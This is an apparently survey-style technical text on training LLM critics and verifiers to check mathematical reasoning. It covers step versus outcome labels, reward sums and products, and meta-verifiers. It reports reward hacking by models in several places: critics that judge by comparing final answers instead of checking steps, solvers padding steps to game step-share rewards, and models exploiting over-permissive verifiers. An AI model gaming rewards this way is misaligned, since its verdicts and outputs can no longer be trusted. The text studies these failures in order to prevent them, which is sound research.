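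In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a solver that earns more reward the more often its answer appears among its own sampled answers. Under similar rewards, models had collapsed into giving the same answer to different problems. Setting the gradient to zero on the answer tokens prevented this collapse while leaving the answer visible to the model. Without this mask, the collapse returned and average scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A critic's trainer could similarly leave the verdict out of the update. But a critic that compares answers instead of checking steps does so before it gives the verdict, and the update would still reinforce those earlier tokens.

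The answer can also influence the example critiques used for fine-tuning. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the model that writes these critiques sees a reference solution, which the trained verifier does not. Any solution with the right final answer can serve as the reference, so solution B would qualify. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar practice on solvers with 935 math problems and finds that models learn less from reasoning written by a model that was shown the answer. Critiques written this way may have the same weakness, but the experiment did not include critics.

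### How wrong steps lead to right answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) acknowledged that answer matching mislabels solutions like B. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues examined how this happens. Four annotators read solutions by a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers alone, and sorted the flaws in those that reached the right answer into six types.

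| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | writes the right value after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assumes the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
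| Irrelevant error | finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

Step 3 of solution B is closest to an unverified assumption, because its rule happens to hold for a 200-euro coat.

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. Mang and colleagues consider memorized answers a likely contributor, though the evidence is only a correlation and the groups are small. A critic with the same kind of recall could judge a visible answer before writing its critique. This is the best argument for hiding the final answer, although the critic could still recall it and look for it in the derivation.

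How often solutions reach the right answer through wrong steps depends heavily on the problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds such solutions more often on harder benchmarks, and ProcessBench shows the same pattern. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that 17.0% of the college-level science and mathematics solutions their experts annotated had a right answer and a flawed derivation. Their benchmark favors solutions that are hard to judge, so the share may be lower in ordinary data. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems that their own model had solved only through flawed reasoning. The derivations were flawed for 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

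### Finding and labeling such solutions

Human marking is the most direct method. Wang and colleagues had 18 experts give each solution one label for the answer and another for the answer and derivation together. The rarer the flawed solutions are, the more people have to read. At ProcessBench's rates, finding 1,000 flawed solutions with right answers means reading about 28,600 right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, but only about 1,900 to Omni-MATH problems. If most of the flawed cases come from hard problems, the trainer also needs valid solutions to those problems. Otherwise, the critic can again judge the problem instead of the solution.

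Simple rules can find some cases with little compute. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) includes a check for named quantities whose values change between non-adjacent steps. Solution B would pass because no quantity in it changes value.

Sampled continuations miss solution B too, as shown earlier, because they catch a flaw only if it usually derails the solver.

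A judge model can read the steps instead. Mang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed well with their annotators on which right answers had flawed derivations (F1 of 0.90 for detecting flawed solutions). To build a smaller judge, they had Gemini write a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, and trained a 4B model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Its F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a prompted Qwen3-4B that received only a list of flaw types and 0.38 for a 7B process reward model. But 17.6% of the solutions it scored a perfect 10 were flawed, so a trainer who used these scores as labels would still teach the critic to accept many bad steps.

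Trainers can also create cases artificially, but the errors can be easy to spot. Changing the last line of solution A to "The answer is 192" produces a right answer with a wrong step, but the solution's calculation still gives 200. A critic could reject it for that mismatch without checking step 3.

### The effect on the reward and on critics

Suppose the verdict now covers the steps, so the label for solution B is "incorrect". The careful critic and the guesser each earn 1, and the answer-comparer earns 0. The mean is 2/3, so the answer-comparer's advantage is −2/3 and the others get +1/3 each. This change penalizes comparing answers but not inventing faults. Penalizing invented faults also requires a reward for naming the right step. The instructions have to change too. Yang and colleagues, for example, define "True" to mean that the boxed answer is correct, so "True" would be the right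 verdict on solution B under their instructions.

Adding a few cases will not make much difference. If half of the solutions are valid and the rest have wrong answers, a critic that compares answers perfectly earns an average reward of 1. Replacing half of the wrong-answer solutions with cases like B lowers this to 0.75. The average falls to 0.5 only if every solution has a right answer and half are flawed. The critic then gets no practice on solutions that end in a wrong answer.

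Existing critics have room to improve. Four specialized verifiers gave the right verdict on only 4.7% to 11.9% of Wang and colleagues' solutions with right answers and flawed derivations, compared with 22.1% for Qwen3-4B and 45.9% for gpt-oss-120B. The comparison exaggerates the specialized verifiers' weakness because they ran with their own instructions, while the general models were explicitly told to check the derivation.

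Kawabata and Sugawara measured the effect of better positive examples on a trained verifier. Llama-2 compared solutions with right answers in pairwise tournaments, and each winner became a positive example. This raised the share of questions on which the verifier chose the valid solution from 38.9% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge (science questions), from 30.1% to 39.0% on StrategyQA, and from 36.0% to 40.9% on DROP. They attribute the smaller gain on DROP to its arithmetic, where flawed reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. The method is meant to keep flawed solutions out of the positive examples but does not add them as negative ones, so the experiment tests only half of the proposed change.

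Mang and colleagues' rubric model comes closer. They trained it with reinforcement learning to match Gemini's scores on solutions of varied quality, so the scores it gave depended on the reasoning as well as the answer. But the model also reads a rubric, so we can't tell how much of its own 0.69 score came from the training data.

Solvers benefit from rewards that take the derivation into account. When Wang and colleagues required both a right answer and a derivation that gpt-oss-120B accepted, a 14B solver's average score rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, although its score on one of the seven benchmarks fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. Training with the rubric model reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 but increased irrelevant errors from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer derivations.

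### Suspicious critics and visible answers

Training on many flawed solutions with right answers can make a critic more likely to reject correct work. Suppose a critic catches 70% of these flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. At ProcessBench's rate, about 35 of 1,000 grade-school solutions with right answers are flawed. The critic would catch about 25 of them and reject 97 valid ones, so four out of five rejections would be wrong. On Omni-MATH, where more of the solutions with right answers are flawed, only about 12% of the same critic's rejections would be wrong.

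Labeling rules affect this too. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts skipped intermediate steps as flaws, so a short but sound solution could be labeled bad. Under Wang and colleagues' prompt, a derivation instead counts as correct unless it contains a fundamental error.

How much harm a critic does by rejecting too much depends on how it is used. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models of up to 4B parameters on tasks built from permit-and-forbid rules, where software can check the reasons exactly. Models learned to exploit verifiers that accepted too much, while verifiers that rejected too much only weakened the training signal. The paper therefore recommends erring towards rejection when training against a verifier. A teacher or an author who has to investigate every rejection would probably prefer a critic that errs towards acceptance.

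A critic trained on masked solutions will normally see the final answer when it is used. It may then go back to comparing answers, since nothing in training discouraged this. Masking answers in use as well would match training, but a separate check would have to catch errors in the last line. Mixing masked and unmasked solutions in training would prepare the critic for both formats, but the unmasked ones would again reward comparing answers.

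Reading the critiques may not reveal the shortcut. When Wu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, their models explicitly cited it in only about 20% of responses on average. A more direct test is to give the critic the same derivation with different final answers. If it is checking the steps, it should flag step 3 of solution A whether the final answer is 200, 192 or masked.

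## Combining step labels with outcome labels

A trainer can also use both kinds of label. Outcome labels are plentiful and easy to collect, but a critic can match them without checking the steps. Step labels show where the error is, but human ones are scarce and automatic ones are noisy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that step-level rewards often beat outcome rewards for choosing among finished solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the trained model can exploit errors in the rewards.

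A trainer can combine step labels with outcome labels by adding the two rewards, multiplying them, training on step labels first and outcome labels later, or using outcome labels to remove doubtful step labels.

### Adding and multiplying the rewards

Let *V* be 1 if the critic's verdict matches the outcome label, and *L* be 1 if the step it names matches the step label. Otherwise they are 0. On a valid solution, *L* is 1 if the critic reports no error. The weighted sum is

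*r* = λ*V* + (1 − λ)*L*,

where λ is the weight on the verdict. The product is *r* = *V* × *L*, so the critic has to get both right. The table shows both rewards on solution A, with λ = 0.5.

| Critic | *V* | *L* | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful critic | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 | 1 | +2/3 |
| Answer-comparer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Guesser | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/3 |

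The careful critic scores higher under both rewards. The product gives advantages twice as large, but the original version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the two sets of advantages identical.

The sum and the product differ when no critic finds the error. Suppose we replace the careful critic with one that accepts solution A. Under the sum, the answer-comparer and the guesser earn 0.5 each and the accepting critic earns 0. The first two each get an advantage of +1/6, so training reinforces both shortcuts. Under the product, all three earn 0 and the group provides no training signal.

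A smaller λ solves this problem only in the version of GRPO without the division. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the advantages in that version to a fifth of their size, but the original version scales them back up to the same +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. In the original version, any positive weight on the verdict therefore has the same effect as a verdict-only reward when only the verdicts differ within a group. Such groups are common early in training. By the earlier estimate, about a quarter of the groups from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contain no correct location.

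The product often adds nothing to the location reward. If the verdict follows from the named step and the two labels agree, a critic that names the right step also has the right verdict, so *V* × *L* = *L*. The product can differ from *L* only if the labels disagree or the critic can contradict itself, for example by naming step 3 and then accepting the solution.

The product also can't use solutions that have only an outcome label. With 10,000 step-labeled solutions and 100,000 others, it can train on only the 10,000. The sum can use the other 100,000 by rewarding only the verdict, but that reward may then dominate training because it applies to ten out of eleven solutions. Sampling the step-labeled solutions more often would reduce this imbalance.

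### Conflicting labels and the choice of weight

On solution B, the outcome label is "correct" but the step label is 3. If the verdict covers the whole solution, the careful critic earns 1 − λ for naming step 3, the answer-comparer earns λ for accepting the solution, and the guesser earns 0. The careful critic earns more than the answer-comparer only if λ is below 0.5. At 0.5, training reinforces finding the error and missing it equally. If the two rewards are multiplied instead, all three critics earn 0, so the critic being trained learns nothing about this kind of error from the group.

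The trainer can remove the conflict between step and outcome labels by deriving the outcome label from the step labels wherever reliable step labels exist. Alternatively, the trainer can define the verdict as a judgment of the final answer only, as Fan and colleagues do.

The weight also affects how readily an unsure critic rejects a solution. As before, let *w* be the probability that the solution is wrong and *q* the probability that the critic would then name the right step. If the labels agree, naming a step earns *w*(λ + (1 − λ)*q*) on average and reporting no error earns 1 − *w*, so rejecting pays if

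*w* > 1 / (1 + λ + (1 − λ)*q*).

For a critic that finds one error in five, weighting the step and outcome rewards equally lowers the threshold for rejecting a solution from 83% to 62.5%. Adding the two rewards can therefore help a critic that accepts too many solutions. Tian and colleagues used such a sum for wrong solutions, and their critic became much stricter.

### Experiments with sums and products

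The closest test of multiplying the two scores comes from critics of images. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to judge whether an image matches its prompt and to draw a box around any error. In the joint version, the reward on a flawed image was the verdict score multiplied by the overlap between the critic's box and the labeled one. In the separate version, every image trained the verdict, and a second copy of each flawed image trained only the box.

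Separate training did slightly better. On a benchmark of verdicts, one model started at 0.650 and reached 0.668 with separate training, against 0.661 without it. The other started at 0.654 and reached 0.680, against 0.671. On a test of locating objects in images, the first model scored 0.791 against 0.780, and the second 0.866 against 0.847. The results include no critic trained on verdicts alone, so they don't show how much the boxes helped.

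Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by proving that the product scales down the training signal for the box by the critic's verdict accuracy, because a good box gets no reward when the verdict is wrong. They argue that the signal almost disappears early in training, when accuracy is low. But even random guessing gets half of the verdicts right. The signal is more likely to disappear if the critic accepts nearly everything, as many untrained math critics do, because its accuracy on flawed solutions is then close to zero. A math trainer could reproduce the separate version by adding a second copy of each flawed solution and scoring the critic there only on the step it names.

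*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a much larger gap. It trains models to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs. Models trained with an all-or-nothing reward succeeded at generating code 71.0% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a reward that also gave credit for each part of the proof that passed. On a second task, repairing annotations, the rates were much closer, at 75.2% and 76.7%. The runs used the same environment, settings and number of training steps, so the reward probably caused the differences. However, partial credit is safer in this setting than in a reward that adds step and verdict scores for math critics, because a proof checker confirms every part that earns credit, whereas a critic can earn the verdict's share by guessing.

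Adding step and outcome rewards with fixed weights has worked poorly for training solvers. *VeriGate* added the outcome reward to the reward for every step, with weights from 0 to 1, and found this less effective than keeping the two signals separate with a gate. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several process rewards, including weighted mixtures with the outcome reward. None provided a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets.

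*ScalePRM* shows how adding a step score to a verdict score can fail. One of its solver rewards weighted the share of steps that a critic marked correct at 0.4 and the critic's verdict at 0.6. This reward did worst of the four in the study because the solver learned to split simple operations into many easy steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between two points in training.

A critic can't add steps to the solution it reads, but if it is rewarded for the share of steps it labels correctly, it can still score well without finding any errors. If the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 9, a critic that accepts every step gets at least 80% of the labels right. Rewarding the critic only for identifying the position of the first error avoids this. None of these experiments compares a sum, a product and each label alone on the same math critic, so the choice between them is based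 mostly on the calculations above.

### Step labels first, outcome labels later

Training in stages avoids having to choose a weight. The critic first learns from step labels how to check a solution, then trains on a larger set of outcome labels. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which trains a critic of scientific images, uses this order in reinforcement learning. The first stage rewards the critic for covering a list of checkpoints in its reasoning, and the second rewards its final judgment, explanation and editing instructions. *SciGen-Verifier* argues that introducing outcome rewards too early would make training unstable, because a useful explanation depends on a correct judgment.

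*Stepwise Think-Critique* follows a similar order in mathematics, with a single 1.5B model that writes a solution and judges each step as it goes. For the first stage, GPT-5 wrote critiques and step labels for solutions sampled from the model. The researchers discarded solutions where GPT-5 misjudged the final answer, along with badly formatted and overlong ones, and fine-tuned on the remaining 5,056 of 10,000.

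The reinforcement learning stage used no step labels. For about 450 updates, training rewarded only correct answers and formatting. It then alternated every 40 updates between rewarding answers and rewarding critiques, to limit conflict between the two goals. The critique reward was 1 if the model correctly judged its own final answer. This reward was used to train only the critique tokens, and judgments of earlier steps received no separate reward.

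The table gives averages over five benchmarks. F1 here combines accuracy on correct steps (or answers) with accuracy on wrong ones, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

| Version | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps accepted | Step F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 31.1% | 94.3% | 45.9 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% | 46.4 | 34.3 |
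| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% | 67.4 | 56.1 |

Rewarding the model for judging the final answer thus also improved its judgments of earlier steps, but it led to more false alarms. The model may be less likely than a separate critic to take the shortcut of comparing answers, because it is judging an answer it has just worked out itself.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Each version judged its own solutions, so the versions were tested on different material. The step labels for the test came from GPT-5-mini, which marked 19.2% of steps as wrong on one benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 10.1%. But switching to Claude's labels barely changed the critic's F1, from 71.0 to 71.4.

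The run without the critique reward shows that the outcome labels helped. But the study reports no run that skipped the step-labeled fine-tuning or continued with step labels during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that the order matters. The second stage rewards only verdicts, so the earlier advice to stop before the critic's step judgments get worse applies here too.

### Keeping only labels that agree

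Outcome labels can also help clean the step labels, since Monte Carlo labels derive from final answers. Consensus filtering, described earlier, keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model mark the same step as the first error. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team sampled eight continuations per step and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

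Agreement is informative if the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose each independently finds the right location 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong locations at random. They agree on the right location for 36% of solutions and on a wrong one for 4%. The filter keeps 40% of the data, and 90% of the labels it keeps are right.

The real filter kept a similar share in the experiment described earlier. In a larger experiment, the team filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million and compared two ways of turning success rates into labels. One called a step correct if any continuation from it succeeded, and the other scored the step from 0 to 1 by the share of continuations that succeeded. The two performed about equally before filtering, but the yes-or-no labels did much better afterwards. The team suggests that fractional scores make correct and incorrect steps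 harder to tell apart, since many correct steps score below 1.

Filtering leaves the critic with mostly errors that the solver can't repair. If the true success rate after step 3 of solution A is 3 in 16, all eight continuations fail only about 19% of the time. Otherwise, the step's Monte Carlo label is "correct", the judge presumably labels it incorrect, and the filter deletes the solution.

The team's final classifiers still found other errors. The 7B version, trained on filtered data, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for its own judge when prompted as a critic. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps, it located 56.0% of the errors. A classifier trained on human labels located 28.2%, and one trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels 1.2%. The training sets differed in size and content, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of filtering,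 but they show that a critic can learn to catch errors like the one in solution B even if the filter removes many such cases.

The study has no matched outcome-only control. The nearest comparison is a 72B outcome model that scored 38.9 on ProcessBench when the team ran it on each prefix, but its training differed in other ways.

### Voting on step labels

*ScalePRM* creates step labels without using final answers. It took eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B verify each solution 16 times. In the step-level version, a majority vote decided the label of each step, and one of the verifications that matched the majority label on every step became the training example. A simpler version took a vote only on the verdict and picked a verification that agreed with the majority verdict. For comparison, a third method gave the verifier the reference answer.

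The study then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 examples from each method, without reinforcement learning. The table gives average ProcessBench F1 for critics that output only judgments and for critics that also write their reasoning. Before this fine-tuning, the prompted model scored 52.2.

| Source of training examples | Judgments only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
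| Verification with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Most of the gain came from voting itself, since voting on steps instead of verdicts added less than one point. In a sample of 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, the step-level vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single verification.

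*ScalePRM* argues that showing the verifier the reference answer makes it approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. If so, using outcome information to label steps can bring the shortcut of comparing answers into the labels. But verification with the reference answer scored 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than a single verification without it. The voting methods did better than both, but they used 16 times as many verifications, and the study does not combine voting with a reference answer. It therefore shows that extra verifications can replace the reference answer, but not that the answer does harm.

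The study includes an outcome-only critic, but compares it with the other critics only as a source of rewards for training a solver. The solver averaged 33.5% on three benchmarks with the outcome-only critic, 34.0% with the critic that output step judgments, and 41.1% with the critic that wrote out its reasoning. Step labels alone therefore made almost no difference to the solver. The critic that wrote out its reasoning produced the better solver even though it scored lower on ProcessBench than the critic that output step judgments.

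### Errors that the critic learns to copy

Voting and filtering remove random errors better than systematic ones. Suppose random mistakes flip a share ε of the outcome labels. A right verdict then gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε, a difference of 1 − 2ε. With 20% of labels flipped, the difference falls from 1 to 0.6, so the critic learns more slowly but still in the right direction. Answer matching, however, labels every solution like B "correct", so the wrong verdict always gets the higher reward on those solutions and more data reinforces the mistake.

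*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on noisy rewards, similarly concludes that whether the trained model can exploit an error matters more for the result than how often the error occurs. A trainer who inspects a sample of labels should therefore look for patterns in the mistakes as well as count them. Sixteen votes from one verifier don't help if it misreads a certain kind of step every time, and a consensus filter keeps a bad label if both sources make the same mistake.

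Some remedies target a known pattern of label errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects Monte Carlo labels that overrate a wrong step because the solver later fixes it. *SCAN* reduces noise by accounting for the confidence of the model that generated the data.

### A comparison with outcome labels alone

A trainer with only noisy step labels may do better without them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained classifiers on the same public dataset with either its Monte Carlo labels or only its outcome labels. Their classifier outputs a probability *p*ₜ that the solution contains an error by step *t*. To compare these probabilities with a single outcome label, they combine them into a weighted average,

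*P* = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, with *w*ₜ proportional to e^(*p*ₜ/α).

Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. If the classifier gives the five steps of solution A probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, then *P* is 0.63 with α = 1, compared with a plain average of 0.52.

When trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the outcome-only classifier averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels and 29.1 for the one trained on *SCAN*'s cleaned-up labels. With a 3B Llama model, the scores were 37.6, 21.8 and 25.9. Jia and colleagues chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may inflate that part of the score slightly, but not enough to explain the outcome-only classifier's lead.

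In a second experiment, they derived the outcome labels from human step labels, so that a solution like B counted as wrong. With a well-chosen α, a classifier trained only on these whole-solution labels performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. Outcome labels that take the reasoning into account may therefore be more useful than step labels full of systematic errors. These classifiers don't write critiques, so the result may not carry over to critics trained with GRPO.

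The same work shows how one signal can dominate the other. When Jia and colleagues used the highest probability instead of the weighted average, the model soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step and gave the earlier steps a trivial value. The Qwen team found a milder form of this in four published step-scoring models. In more than 40% of solutions, these models gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually appears.

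Choosing the mix of step and outcome labels by how well the critic picks right answers can hide weakness at locating errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, critics trained on Monte Carlo labels were the best at choosing among eight solutions (65.9%, against 65.3% with labels from an LLM judge and 64.9% with human labels) but the worst at locating errors.

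## Rewarding critiques whose stated errors are real and support the verdict

Step and outcome labels, even combined, don't show whether a critique gives the right reason. In the audit described earlier, nine of the 47 errors that Fan and colleagues' critic located came with a wrong or inadequate explanation, and a reward based on step numbers would have given full credit for all nine. Penalizing such critiques during training requires reading them. Experts are too slow to read every sampled output, so trainers use a second language model, the meta-verifier.

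### Two demands on a critique

A meta-verifier can check whether the verdict follows from the critique and whether the errors named in the critique exist. Four critiques of solution A show that these checks are separate.

| Critique of solution A | Verdict | Does the verdict follow? | Does the named error exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 is wrong because 20% of 160 is 32 | incorrect | yes | yes |
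| Step 1 takes the percentage of the wrong amount | incorrect | yes | no |
| Step 3 is wrong because 20% of 160 is 32 | correct | no | yes |
| Every step is fine | correct | yes | none named |

The guesser wrote the critique in the second row. Its verdict follows from the error it states, because a solution that started from the wrong amount would be wrong. But step 1 correctly takes 20% of 200, so that error is not real. The critique in the last row passes both checks because it names no errors, so a trainer still needs the outcome label to penalize it.

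Checking whether a verdict follows from a critique requires no mathematics. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o reads a model's verdict on a piece of code and its explanation, and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, under instructions not to judge the code itself. An auditor prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) accepts a negative verdict if the explanation identifies at least one missing, contradicted or insufficient part. The guesser's critique would pass both audits. The reviewing prompt in *ScalePRM* covers both whether the stated errors are real and whether they support the verdict.

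*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines models that judge an answer after reading a debate about it. When these judges rejected a correct answer, they typically built a coherent case for rejecting it, for instance by deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. Checking whether a judge's argument is consistent with its verdict would not catch these errors.

### Rewarding agreement alone

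Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the verdict but did not check whether the reasoning was true. Their model compares two responses to a question about an image and picks the better one. When they rewarded only the choice, the model sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then output 1. They added a referee model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to check that the two matched, and used the reward

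*r* = *V*(1 + 0.5*C*) + 0.5*F*,

where *V* is 1 for a right choice, *C* is 1 if the reasoning supports it and *F* is 1 for the right format. A right choice earns 2 with matching reasoning and 1.5 without it, while a wrong choice earns at most 0.5. Multiplying *C* by *V* prevents the model from earning the bonus by arguing consistently for the wrong response.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that removing the consistency reward caused significant hallucination and made evaluation unstable, but they give no figures. The reward would not help on solution A, because the careful critic, the answer-comparer and the guesser would each earn 2. All three advantages would therefore be zero, as with a verdict-only reward.

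The closest example in mathematics is a critic of proofs. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward right verdicts but give no credit when a "fluency judge" flags something odd in the critique, such as repetition, irrelevant insertions or a conclusion that the preceding reasoning does not support. The judge is meant to prevent training collapse and does not check the mathematics. In the failed runs that the team inspected, odd passages appeared first, earned rewards whenever the verdict was right, and often led to severe degradation within 5 to 10 updates.

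They also found that critiques accepting a proof were much shorter than critiques rejecting one, because a rejection has to locate the flaw. GRPO's bias towards short successful outputs then reinforced superficial acceptance. Weighting all tokens equally caused the opposite problem, as critiques grew longer and more repetitive. Their compromise gives each token of output *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = 0.6 / (*G*|*o*ᵢ|) + 0.4 / Σ|*o*ⱼ|,

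where *G* is the number of outputs in the group and |*o*ᵢ| is the length of output *i*. If a group contains a 200-token acceptance and an 1,800-token rejection, GRPO gives each token of the acceptance 9 times the weight of a token in the rejection. The compromise reduces this to about 4.6 times.

Training with both changes on a varied set of about 20,900 labeled proofs raised the 32B critic's verdict accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labeled proofs. This shows that the recipe as a whole improves verdicts, but not that the errors named in the critiques are real.

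In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), a judge decides whether a case satisfies a set of rules and is rewarded when its decision agrees with judgments on the individual rules. Those judgments come from the model before training, so the judge can't earn the reward by changing them to fit its decision. But if the original model misjudges a rule, training reinforces a decision based on that mistake. Someone training a math critic could similarly require the verdict "incorrect" whenever the critic marks a step invalid. Software can enforce this requirement, but a critic can still meet it by inventing an error and then giving the verdict "incorrect".

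### Training a meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues built their meta-verifier to catch invented faults. They collected 17,503 proof problems from online contest archives and had a model write and repeatedly refine proofs. Experts graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or severe gap. The critic's first reward, *R*_score, was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's. This reward doesn't penalize invented faults, and it also encourages hedging. If the three grades are equally common, always answering 0.5 earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for always answering 0.

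To train the meta-verifier, Shao and colleagues first trained a critic with this reward and had it evaluate proofs. Mathematical experts then rated the quality of its critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier learned by reinforcement learning to read a problem, a proof and a critique, list any faults in the critique and predict the experts' rating. Its reward had the same form as the critic's. Finally, they continued training the critic with the product

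*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

where *R*_format is 1 if the output contains the required parts and 0 otherwise, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The critic also trained on the experts' ratings of critiques, so the final model could do both jobs.

The rating rules put most weight on whether the claimed defects exist and whether the critique analyzes them accurately. A critique gets 0 if all the defects it claims are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If none are unfounded, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it expresses something inaccurately or gives a grade that does not match the defects.

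Suppose an expert gives solution A a 0 because the mistake in step 3 invalidates the answer. The table shows how these rules apply to several correctly formatted critiques.

| Critique of solution A | Grade | *R*_score | *R*_meta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names step 3 and invents a fault in step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invents a fault in step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
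| Names step 3 but gives full marks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three critiques would earn the same under the grade reward alone. The product distinguishes them without requiring the experts to mark the wrong step in each training proof. The product also discourages hedging, since a critic that always answers 0.5 and names no defects now earns 1/3 on average instead of 2/3, because its grade never matches its analysis.

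As the last row shows, the rating rules deliberately count a critique that finds no defects as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors, so only the grade reward penalizes missed errors. Once the critic has named one real error that justifies the grade, it gains nothing by reporting a second, and if the second objection is unfounded, the rating falls from 1 to 0.5. The reward therefore favors naming only one error the critic is confident about, which is enough to reject a proof but less useful to an author who wants to repair it.

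### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 shows

The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings that showed critique quality rising on held-out proofs. The critic may therefore have learned to name real errors, or it may have learned to avoid claims that this meta-verifier rejects. Experts could distinguish these explanations by rating critiques from before and after the additional training without knowing which were which.

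Under these rating rules, a critic can raise its average rating by dropping doubtful objections, without finding more real errors. This makes its critiques more trustworthy, but a trainer who needs thorough critiques should also measure how many of the known errors they mention.

Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train the model that writes proofs. When they asked it to write and evaluate a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore gave the proof's grade a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-evaluation, which they scored by *R*_score × *R*_meta, a weight of 0.24. For a fatally flawed proof, the model gets a reward of 0 if it claims the proof is correct and 0.24 if it grades the proof 0 and names only real defects. For a correct proof with an accurate self-evaluation, it gets 1.

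Later work has borrowed parts of this design. For *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Moshkov, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned on about 415,000 examples, including 52,016 of meta-verification. In reinforcement learning, they used largely the same reward for proofs but dropped the self-evaluation term. They did not isolate the effect of either choice.

### Labeling new proofs without experts

Meta-verification can also reduce the need for experts. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Their critic analyzed each new proof several times, and several meta-verifications checked each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis counted as valid if most checks confirmed it. If enough valid analyses agreed on the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went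 to experts or were left out of the training data.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

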